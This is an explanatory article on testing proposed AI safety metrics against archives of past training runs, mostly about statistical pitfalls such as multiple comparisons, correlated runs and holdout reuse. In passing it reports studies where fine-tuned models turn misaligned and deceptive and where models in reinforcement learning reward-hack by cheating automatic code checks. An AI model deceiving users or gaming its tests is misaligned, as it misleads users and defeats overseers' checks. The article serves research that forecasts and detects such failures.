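# Testing new AI safety metrics on the results of past experiments

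## What it means to test a safety metric on past experiments

Retrospective validation means testing a proposed measurement against results that already exist. In AI safety, the measurement is a candidate metric, a quantity that researchers hope will predict a later safety-relevant result, such as whether a language model will start to deceive its users after further training. Because new training is slow and expensive, researchers can first compute the metric for models they have already trained and check whether it would have identified the ones that went wrong. Similarly, medical researchers test new blood markers on frozen samples from patients whose later health they know, and traders test trading rules on old prices.

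### Runs, archives and outcomes

A language model is a very large set of numbers used to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts those numbers in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts a finished model (the base model) using a smaller dataset. A run is one completed round of training or fine-tuning, with its settings, logs and results.

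In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly flawed data, here code with security holes, begins to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. Their fine-tuning runs were small. Each went once through 5,400 code examples in 43 steps, and the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every five steps. They trained each of twelve openly available models under two random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. Two models became misaligned under both seeds and three under only one, so whether the same training recipe produces a misaligned model can depend on the seed.

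An archive is a stored set of runs whose results researchers already know or could look up. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built one from 325 runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on programming problems. Building it took about 9,000 hours of processor time. For every step, they recorded the model's answers, the rewards, and whether each answer was a "reward hack", meaning the model cheated the automatic check, for example by supplying its own tests. Archives also exist for ordinary training. *DataDecide* (2025) is a suite of models in 14 sizes trained on 25 text collections, with more than 30,000 checkpoints. Researchers built it to study how well small runs predict which data will work best for a large model.

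The outcome is the result that the metric should predict. Often it is a misbehaviour rate, which depends on how researchers measure it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had two other language models grade each answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for behaviour. They discarded answers that scored 50 or less for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for behaviour. The choice of questions matters as much as the grading. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the study that first reported emergent misalignment, eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards gave a rate of 20%, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%.

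Models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those same eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight specific behaviours, on a scale where 0 is no change from the base model and 1 is the worst possible result. The largest gaps were most often in deception. A metric could therefore predict the overall rate well but predict deception poorly.

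### What can serve as a candidate metric

Almost any number can be tested as a safety metric, provided researchers can compute it before the outcome occurs. Some metrics are based on a model's activations, the intermediate values between its input and output. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used only the base model to measure how far the activations for a test question were from the average for the training data. Other metrics describe the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how coherently a dataset pushed towards a particular failure, such as flattery or deception, and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general.

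A third source is a small evaluation early in training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) asked checkpoints from reinforcement learning whether a given solution to a programming problem solved the task, whether the automatic test would accept it, and what the test might fail to check. Scores on these questions rose before cheating became common and helped forecast how much cheating would follow.

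Safety metrics need testing because plausible ones can fail. The most obvious early evaluation is to count how often a model cheats before training begins. Deng and colleagues found that this count did not reliably predict how soon cheating would dominate, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point.

The number of candidate metrics also grows quickly. A modern model has dozens of layers, and an activation score computed at each layer is a separate metric. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict behaviour after fine-tuning from activations along 150 random directions.

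### An invented archive of sixty runs

Suppose a laboratory has fine-tuned five base models, A to E, on the same twelve datasets and measured a misbehaviour rate for each of the sixty runs. Its researchers have fifty candidate metrics to try. This setup is similar to a real experiment in which Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets, for a total of 104 runs.

The simplest validation takes a single metric, on which a high score should mean high risk. The researchers compute it for every run, using only material from before the outcome, and set the scores beside the misbehaviour rates. Six of the sixty runs might look like this:

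| Run | Metric score | Rank by score | Misbehaviour rate | Rank by rate | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 4% | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 7% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3 | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 4 | 9% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 5 | 1% | 1 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 38% | 6 | 0 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. The most common version, Pearson's, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For these six runs it is 0.78, which is high almost entirely because of run 6. Without that run, the correlation is −0.18.

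Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of the runs. If no two runs tie, the formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of runs and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 26 and n is 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 156/210, or about 0.26. The metric ranked the worst run correctly, but its ordering of the others was nearly useless. Rank correlation is useful in practice because a laboratory choosing among recipes mostly wants to know which are riskier.

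Suppose the rank correlation over all sixty runs is 0.30. To estimate how often a worthless metric would do as well by luck, we can shuffle the sixty misbehaviour rates among the runs at random, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many thousands of times. About 2% of the shuffles will give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.30, so the p-value is 0.02. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value more generally as the probability that a test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation were correct.

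People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. One common error is to read the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.02 means that if the metric were worthless, and the other assumptions of the analysis held, luck would produce a result at least this strong 2% of the time, not that the metric has a 2% chance of being worthless. Greenland and colleagues stress that these assumptions also cover how the analysis was conducted, including that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small.

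If the researchers adjusted the metric while looking at the sixty rates, perhaps by trying several layers and keeping the best, the metric will partly fit chance features of these runs and do worse on others. This problem is called overfitting, and the usual safeguard is to hold out some of the data. For example, the researchers might develop the metric on the 48 runs from models A to D, then test the finished version once on the twelve runs from model E.

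*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify trusting a held-out score. For runs, these mean that the held-out runs played no part in developing the metric, that they are independent draws from the same population as the runs the metric will later apply to, and that there are enough of them. Model E's runs meet the first condition but may not meet the other two. With only twelve runs, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 for its p-value to fall below 0.05, so a metric with a real but modest relation to misbehaviour would usually miss that threshold.

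If the metric does badly on the held-out runs, the laboratory can drop it, having spent little money. If it does well, the next step is a prospective test. The researchers record the metric's predictions for new runs, then pay for the training and check the predictions against the results.

### From archive to new runs

Deng and colleagues followed this whole sequence. They fitted a simulator of reward hacking to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict, for eight training recipes on a model several times larger, the step at which half of all answers would be hacks. The predicted and actual orders of the eight recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. The researchers then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems and trained models on them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later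 than under four standard orderings. These last runs are the most persuasive evidence because their outcomes did not exist when the researchers chose the orderings. However, eight recipes is a small sample, and all of them drew on the same pool of problems.

Chen and colleagues tested their forecaster on the five most capable of their 17 models, together with datasets it had not seen. Given one case that turned out badly and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the bad one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only existing outcomes, but holding out the most capable models imitated the real task of predicting a stronger model's outcomes from those of weaker ones.

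Other results are harder to interpret. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the average activations for a training set and added them to the base model's activations while it answered questions, as a stand-in for fine-tuning. For data that subtly teaches a preference for pandas, they predicted that the model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, and the figure after fine-tuning was 30%. For similar data about New York, they predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the figure fell to 3.4% after fine-tuning. They tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, so the close match on pandas is weaker evidence than a single prediction fixed beforehand would be.

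Searching over settings in this way is exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns and produces hypotheses. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis stated in advance, on data other than those that suggested it. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to research on methods. It surveys 115 biostatistics articles and argues that most published studies of methods are exploratory, even when presented as confirmatory. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes a machine-learning version of the problem, in which researchers try various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising.

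Searching the sixty-run archive for the best of fifty metrics is exploration. A confirmatory test, or the closest thing to one that old data allow, applies a single metric, with its formula and pass mark already fixed, to runs that weren't used to select it. A registered plan, which is a dated record of the intended analysis, lets outsiders see whether the work was exploratory or confirmatory.

### Why researchers use archives, and what can go wrong

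The most obvious reason to reuse past experiments is that it saves computing. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations only once because repeats would have needed far more computing, and a laboratory that already has such a set of results has good reason to use it again. Calculating a metric often takes little computing by comparison. In one of the cases that Wang and colleagues timed, the prediction took 449 seconds of processor time and the fine-tuning took 2,519. Past results are also available immediately, while a new set of runs may take weeks.

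Safety is another reason to test metrics on past experiments. Chen and colleagues object to the standard practice of auditing models after training because a misaligned model already exists by the time anyone catches it. Nobody should reproduce some outcomes, such as successful sabotage by a model in use, just to test a metric, so existing records may be the only evidence available.

A good result on an archive can mislead in four ways. First, with fifty metrics and only sixty runs, the best metric will probably look useful even if none is. Second, the runs are related, since twelve share each base model. In the data of Domingues and colleagues, the average shift towards misbehaviour was 0.565 for one base model and 0.001 for another, so a metric that merely distinguished between base models could appear to predict misbehaviour. Third, an analyst who sees the results before choosing grading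 thresholds may settle, in good faith, on those that favour the metric. Domingues and colleagues checked fifteen combinations of their two thresholds. Fourth, the next model may be unlike the old ones. Fine-tuning affected the two newest of their eight models least, and one hardly changed at all, possibly because its unusual architecture left much of the network out of reach of the fine-tuning method.

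## How easily a useless metric looks good on a small set of runs

Suppose none of the fifty candidate metrics in the invented archive is related to misbehaviour. Some will still look good on sixty runs, and a short calculation shows how good.

### The best of fifty

Assume for now that the runs are independent of one another, and that the metrics are too. A useless metric then has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. The chance that none of fifty useless metrics has one is 0.95^50, or 0.077, so the chance that at least one looks significant is about 92%. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) gives the general formula for N independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten tries, the chance is already 40%.

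The same reasoning gives the typical size of the best correlation among fifty useless metrics. The largest of the fifty correlations stays under a given value only if all fifty do. For that to happen half the time, each must stay under it with probability 0.5^(1/50), or 0.986. The typical best correlation is therefore the value that a single useless metric exceeds 1.4% of the time. For sixty runs, that is a correlation of about 0.32, positive or negative. Reported alone, it would have a p-value of 0.014.

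Useless metrics can also outrank a useful one by chance. If one of the fifty metrics had a true correlation of 0.30 with misbehaviour, it would rank first less than half the time.

Traders face the same problem when they test a trading rule on past prices, which is called backtesting. They usually judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. In *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, Sun and Lyuu (2022) simulated 800 days of prices as a random walk, on which no rule has an expected profit. The version of a simple rule that did best over the first 400 days had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.62 for that period and about −1.02 for the next 400 days.

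They also point out that a rule is suspect if it works well only at isolated settings. On random prices, a second rule did much worse at settings next to its best ones. When the prices did contain a profitable pattern, performance changed smoothly from one setting to the next. By analogy, a laboratory should be suspicious of an activation score that predicts misbehaviour at layer 17 but not at layers 16 or 18.

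### Sixty runs from five base models

The runs in the archive are not independent, because they come in families of twelve that share a base model. ρx is the correlation between the metric scores of two runs from the same family, and ρy is the correlation between their misbehaviour rates. A correlation of 0 means that two runs from the same family are no more alike on that measure than runs from different families, and 1 means that their values are identical.

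Now rescale both columns to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them is then roughly the average of sixty products, each a run's score times its outcome. For a useless metric these products average out to zero in the long run, and the variance of their sum determines how far luck can push the result. If the runs are independent, each adds 1 to that variance, for a total of 60. Within a family of m runs, however, the products for any two runs have a correlation of ρx × ρy, and each run has m − 1 relatives. The variance therefore grows by an inflation factor:

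1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy

With m = 12 and both correlations at 0.7, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.49, or 6.39. Dividing the 60 runs by 6.39 gives about 9.4 effective runs.

The metric from the previous section had a rank correlation of 0.30 and a p-value of 0.02, but the shuffling test that produced this p-value treated all sixty runs as interchangeable. With only about nine effective runs, the p-value is roughly 0.4. By the same calculation, a single useless metric has about an even chance of passing the shuffling test at the usual 0.05 threshold.

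| Useless metrics tried | Chance that at least one has p < 0.05 | Typical best correlation, 60 independent runs | Typical best correlation, 9 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The figure of 0.78 for fifty metrics is somewhat too high for this archive, because nine independent runs only approximate five families of twelve runs. A direct calculation for the five families, assuming normally distributed values, gives a typical best correlation of about 0.65. The family averages can line up almost perfectly by chance, but the scatter of runs within each family lowers the overall correlation. Even so, most researchers would be very pleased with 0.65, which is about twice the figure for sixty independent runs.

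The 0.7 is an assumption, so a laboratory should estimate both correlations from its own archive. If either is zero, the factor is 1 and the families do no harm. The harm is greatest when both correlations are high, as when a metric merely distinguishes between base models that differ widely in misbehaviour.

More runs of the same models would barely help. Doubling the archive to 120 runs, with 24 for each of the five models, would raise the effective number of runs from 9.4 to 9.8. Doubling it by adding five new base models with twelve runs each would raise the effective number to 18.8.

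### Raising the bar

A selection correction raises the standard of evidence as researchers try more alternatives. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For fifty metrics, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. To pass, a metric would need a correlation of about 0.41 on sixty independent runs, or 0.90 on nine. The stricter threshold also makes real correlations easier to miss. Even with sixty independent runs, a metric with a true correlation of 0.30 would pass only about one time in six.

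Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) used it when testing whether language models' readings of company news could predict share prices. For the paper's main model, the most promising of five primary hypotheses had a p-value of 0.054 before Holm's correction and 0.27 after it.

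False discovery rate control is more lenient than Bonferroni or Holm because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, rather than the chance of having any. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all N metrics and compares the k-th smallest with k/N times the tolerated share of false alarms. It accepts every result up to the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. For fifty metrics and a tolerated share of 10%, the thresholds are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. This suits a laboratory that plans to retest whatever it accepts, but Bonferroni or Holm is safer if the laboratory will act on a metric straight away.

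Koshiyama and Firoozye note that such corrections guard against the worst case and so lose much of their statistical power. Fifty metrics that largely duplicate one another are less likely to produce a high correlation by chance than fifty unrelated ones. Resampling methods, which finance adopted for this reason, estimate the overlap from the data. The laboratory could repeat the earlier shuffling test on an archive of runs for all fifty metrics at once, record only the largest correlation from each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as high as the best metric's actual correlation.

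The shuffle must also keep each family's outcomes together, for example by swapping whole sets of twelve between base models. Five sets can be arranged in only 120 ways, so no p-value can fall below 1/120, or about 0.008. A metric could still pass the largest-of-fifty test at 0.05, but none could meet Bonferroni's threshold of 0.001.

Some fields set a higher fixed standard. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known proposal for research on factors, the characteristics said to explain why some shares earn more than others. Because researchers had already tested hundreds of factors, the proposal was to raise the t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) required of new ones from 2.0 to 3.0. With sixty independent runs, this would raise the required correlation from about 0.25 to about 0.37. The chance that at least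 one of fifty useless metrics passes would fall from 92% to about 18%, which is still too high for a fixed standard to replace counting how many metrics were tried.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built the number of tries into the test itself. Their measure corrects for two things that flatter a trading record: choosing the best of many strategies, and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. It starts from the Sharpe ratio that the best of N independent strategies without skill would reach on average:

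SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of strategies with no skill, γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05. The bracket gives the expected maximum of N draws in standard deviations, and multiplying by √V converts it into units of the Sharpe ratio.

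The second step asks how far the observed ratio, SR, lies above that benchmark:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, such as daily profits, and g₃ and g₄ are their skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). The result is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the benchmark would have done worse than the one observed, so a value near 1 is good evidence of skill.

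Dehkordi and colleagues applied this to their own search. They kept a ledger of every variant they evaluated, including filters, text formats, models and trading strategies. The ledger held 545 trials when they ran the strategies on 139 days of test data. For N = 545, the bracket is 3.08. They took V as approximately 1/(T − 1), so √V is 1/√138, or 0.085. Multiplying the two gives a benchmark of 0.26 a day, or about 4.2 a year.

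No strategy came close to the benchmark. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after trading costs, or 0.094 a day, which is about two standard errors below the benchmark. Its deflated probability was 0.024. The probability would have been about 0.87 if the same record had been judged against zero, as if no other strategy had been tried.

The same formula applies to the run archive. With sixty independent runs, the correlation of a useless metric has a standard deviation of 1/√59, or 0.13. For fifty useless metrics, the bracketed term is 2.28, so the highest correlation among them is expected to be about 0.30. (This is slightly lower than the earlier 0.32 because it counts only positive correlations.) A metric with a correlation of 0.30 is therefore no better than the expected best of fifty useless ones. The laboratory would need about 130 independent runs to lower that expected highest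 correlation to 0.20.

Results selected in the trading study also failed to hold up on new data. In a later exploratory search, Dehkordi and colleagues tested 75 combinations of a model and a market condition, and found eight that predicted price moves in two separate three-month periods. On the test data, the effect changed sign for five of the eight and was small for the other three. Trading strategies based on the selected combinations had reached Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 on the earlier data, but all of them lost money on the test data after costs. Selection may not be the whole explanation, since markets also change over time.

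### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio evaluates only the option that was selected, whereas *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) evaluates the process that selected it. The paper defines the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the option that performs best on one part of the data will rank below the median of all options on the rest.

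They estimate it by repeated splitting:

1. Put the results in a table, with a row for each time period and a column for each strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as sixteen.
3. Choose half the blocks, and find the strategy that performs best on them.
4. Find where that strategy ranks on the other half.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 choices.
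6. Calculate the share of choices for which the winner ranked below the median.

If the options are pure noise, this share should be around 50%, because the winner on one half has no advantage on the other. Bailey and colleagues tested a seasonal trading rule with 8,800 combinations of settings on 1,000 days of random-walk prices. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. Repeated splitting gave a 55% probability of overfitting, which fell to 13% when they added a real monthly pattern to the prices.

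The paper suggests rejecting a strategy if the probability exceeds 5%, but that rule would have rejected this real pattern too. The probability can also be high when all the options are good and none is clearly best.

More data helped a great deal in their simulations. With 99 skill-free strategies and one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, they estimated the probability at 70–80% from 1,000 days of data and 40–50% from 2,000. Doubling the number of strategies instead of the data raised it slightly, to 75–85%. These figures are higher than an ordinary search would give, because each skill-free series was adjusted to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, so any gain in one half had to be offset by a loss in the other.

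For a safety archive, the rows would be runs and the columns metrics, with performance measured by rank correlation. If runs from every base model appear in both halves, a metric that only distinguishes the models will do well in both, and the estimated probability of overfitting will be misleadingly low. The laboratory can avoid this by keeping all runs from the same base model in one block, but there are only ten ways to split five models into groups of two and three.

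Koshiyama and Firoozye make the related objection that the original method's splits reuse the same blocks, so their results are highly correlated. The 12,870 splits therefore contain much less information than 12,870 separate tests. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the probability to search for the best option, since choosing the one with the lowest value would be another form of overfitting.

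### Counting what was tried

All these corrections depend on knowing what the researchers tried. According to Bailey and colleagues, people who publish backtests almost never report how many strategies they tried. Bailey and colleagues compare leaving out failed strategies to removing patients from a drug trial once the drug has failed to help them. Adding options that have no chance of working is also misleading, because the best option then easily beats the median.

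The benchmark, which is the best result expected from useless metrics alone, rises fastest over the first few dozen tries. It is 1.57 standard deviations above zero for ten metrics, 2.28 for fifty, 3.08 for 545 and 3.39 for 1,620. Dehkordi and colleagues' ledger reached 1,620 after their exploratory work, so nearly tripling the count raised the benchmark by only a tenth. By contrast, a laboratory that tried fifty metrics and reported only ten would set its benchmark at a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.30.

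Even an honest laboratory may not know how many independent metrics it has effectively tested. Suppose its fifty metrics are ten activation scores, each computed at five neighbouring layers. If the five versions of each score are almost identical, the effective count is close to ten, and a correlation of 0.25 is above the benchmark. If they behave independently, the count is fifty and the same correlation is below it. A log of the metrics doesn't show how much they overlap, but the resampling method described above largely avoids this problem by measuring the overlap directly.

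Researchers also disagree about what counts as a try. Dehkordi and colleagues logged every variant they evaluated, although most of their entries were not Sharpe ratios. Bailey and colleagues would count only the final result of a search in which each step builds on the last, a rule that matters for automated searches. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who share a dataset should also correct for one another's tests, and whether anyone who knows a market's history can analyze it without being influenced by that knowledge. Safety researchers have the same difficulty if they have already read which datasets tend to produce misaligned models. Holding out runs doesn't remove the problem, because each time researchers test a revised metric on those runs, it counts as another try.

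### How stable is first place?

One simple check is to resample the test data and see whether the same option still ranks first. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used survey data to predict how the lives of children from 4,242 American families would turn out. The organisers repeatedly drew new test sets at random from the original one and ranked the models again. The top-ranked model changed in more than half of the new sets for school grades, and in nearly a quarter for grit, a measure of perseverance.

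All the models predicted about equally poorly, so their unstable ranking did not affect the main finding that these outcomes are hard to predict. The instability would matter much more to a laboratory that wanted to adopt a single metric. Such a laboratory could resample whole base models and record how often each metric comes first. If the top metric keeps changing, the laboratory has good reason to take several forward to the next test. Koshiyama and Firoozye mention a formal version of this idea, the model confidence set, which keeps every option that the data cannot distinguish from the best, and so stays large when the data are uninformative.

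## What repeated use of a held-out set does to its value

Suppose the laboratory holds out the twelve runs of model E, tests a metric on them and gets a poor correlation. The researchers look at which runs the metric predicted badly, compute it from another layer instead and test again. The new metric is not independent of the held-out runs, because the researchers used the outcomes of those runs to choose it. This is called adaptive reuse, and adaptive data analysis is the study of what researchers can still conclude after it.

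### Why counting the tries is no longer enough

A selection correction such as Bonferroni's works only if the researchers would have tested the same metrics whatever the results. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) shows how badly it can fail otherwise. In a version of the paper's example adapted to the run archive, a team tests fifty useless, unrelated metrics on sixty independent held-out runs. The correlations are small, typically about 0.1, and the team records only the sign of each. It then flips the sign of the metrics with negative correlations and averages all fifty to make a fifty-first metric.

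Every metric now has a slight positive correlation with the right answer on these particular runs. Averaging the fifty metrics combines these small correlations and cancels much of the noise, so the combined metric will have a correlation of about 0.6 on the held-out runs but about zero on new ones. The Bonferroni threshold for 51 tests is about 0.41, so a worthless metric passes easily.

Bonferroni's correction rests on the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of the separate chances. The sum has to include every metric that the team might have tested. The team used the held-out runs to choose the signs of fifty metrics, and so picked the best-scoring of 2^50 possible combined metrics, or about a quadrillion, but counted it as one try. Few researchers would do this on purpose, but dropping the metrics that did badly on the held-out runs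 and combining the rest has much the same effect, and looks like ordinary model-building.

### How many cases are enough

Simple formulas give the cost of adaptivity for any score that averages values between 0 and 1, such as the share of runs that a metric correctly classifies as safe or unsafe. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, start from the non-adaptive case. If researchers fix T metrics in advance, the number of independent cases they need is

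n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error they will tolerate and δ is the chance that at least one score is off by more than that. For fifty metrics, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 380.

If researchers choose each metric based on earlier results, the simplest valid method is to collect new cases for every metric. This multiplies the number of cases needed by the number of metrics, T, for a total of about 19,000. Doubling the number of metrics to 100 would raise that total to more than 41,000, whereas the number needed for metrics chosen in advance would rise only to about 415. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to reuse one held-out set safely. All of these methods limit what researchers learn from the set.

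### The reusable holdout

The best-known method is Thresholdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Researchers can use the training data however they like, but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. Each question asks for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1. The algorithm works as follows:

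1. Choose a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each question, calculate the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
3. Compare the gap between the two averages with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise for each comparison.
4. If the gap is within the threshold, return the training average unchanged.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus some noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
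6. Once the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and a metric correctly classifies 80% of the training cases. If it correctly classifies 78% of the holdout cases, the algorithm will usually return 80%, and the researchers learn only that the two sets roughly agree. If it correctly classifies 60% of the holdout cases, the algorithm returns a number close to 60% and the researchers lose one unit of budget.

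The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any individual's data. The noise ensures that replacing one holdout case would barely change the probability of any answer, so the researchers cannot learn enough about particular cases to fit their next metric to those cases.

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data in which the variables were unrelated to the label. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label that was equally likely to take either of two values, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a low threshold in size in both, then predicted each label by a vote among the most strongly correlated of these variables.

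With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy of a vote among 500 variables was more than 63% on both sets. About 500 of the 10,000 variables should pass the cutoffs on both sets by luck, and their slight correlations add up just as those of the fifty useless metrics did. When the analyst consulted the holdout set through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy differed from the true accuracy by no more than about 0.04, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, where twenty variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

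The formal guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer will be close to the true population average until the budget runs out, however the researchers choose their questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

For small problems, however, the guarantee is useless. With fifty questions, an error of 0.1, a 5% failure probability and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.3 million holdout cases, nearly seventy times as many as would be needed to collect new data for every step. With the same constants, the method saves data only beyond about 3,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer cases than the proof requires.

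### Revealing less

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder, a leaderboard method for machine-learning competitions that aims to keep only the best score so far accurate. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the old best. With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, there can be only about a hundred improvements, so even a million submissions reveal little about the held-out set. A second version sets the margin automatically from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

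To test this second version of the Ladder, Blum and Hardt simulated a competitor who submits random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels, keeps the better ones and combines them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard gave this worthless entry a score well above chance. The error from such an attack grows with the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. On the Ladder, the error stayed within the range expected from luck. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions through the Ladder from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, and the final rankings barely changed.

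The protection weakens when people pool what they learn. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Analysts who share an archive and compare results are in a similar position.

The Generic Holdout of Nakkiran and Błasiok reveals only whether a metric passed or failed a test fixed beforehand. As long as every metric fails, the researchers could in principle have listed the same tests in advance by assuming each failure, so the union bound applies again. If they stop at the first pass, the chance of a false pass is at most the number of tests times the p-value threshold for each, as in Bonferroni's correction. If they continue until they have k passes from s tests, the bound becomes s^k times the threshold. For fifty tests and two passes, the threshold is multiplied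 by 2,500 instead of 50.

In the example of the fifty useless metrics, a pass mark of 0.41 would almost certainly have failed them all, and the team would never have learned the signs it needed. Thresholdout gives out information and uses up some of its budget each time a metric overfits, which may happen often in a long search. The Generic Holdout stays reliable after a great many failed metrics, but only a few successful ones. But researchers don't learn how narrowly a metric failed, and they need another set of cases to estimate how good a successful one is.

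The table gives the number of cases each method's theorem requires to test fifty metrics with an error of 0.1 and a 5% failure probability. For the Generic Holdout, the error means that a metric passes even though its true score is at least 0.1 below the pass mark.

| Method | What the researchers learn | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty metrics fixed in advance | Every score | 380 |
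| Generic Holdout, stopping at the first pass | Pass or fail | 350 |
| New cases for every adaptive step | Every score | 19,000 |
| The Ladder | The best score so far | More than 30,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of one | Every score, until one metric overfits | 1.3 million |

### What this means for sixty runs

Sixty runs are too few for almost any of these guarantees. With fifty metrics fixed in advance and sixty independent runs, the first formula allows an error of about 0.25, so a metric that seems to classify 75% of runs correctly might be no better than a coin toss. Even a single metric tested once needs about 185 runs to reduce the error to 0.1. If the sixty runs are related and amount to only about nine effective ones, as in the earlier calculation, the error for fifty metrics rises to 0.64. Dividing the archive among fifty adaptive steps would leave about one run for each.

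These formulas also do not apply directly to a rank correlation, because it is not an average of one value per run. Each run's rank depends on the others, and changing one run out of sixty can move the correlation by about 0.1, compared with at most 0.017 for an average of values between 0 and 1. For a useless metric, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.13, at least twice that of such an average. The figure of 380 is therefore too low for a rank correlation, perhaps by a factor of four.

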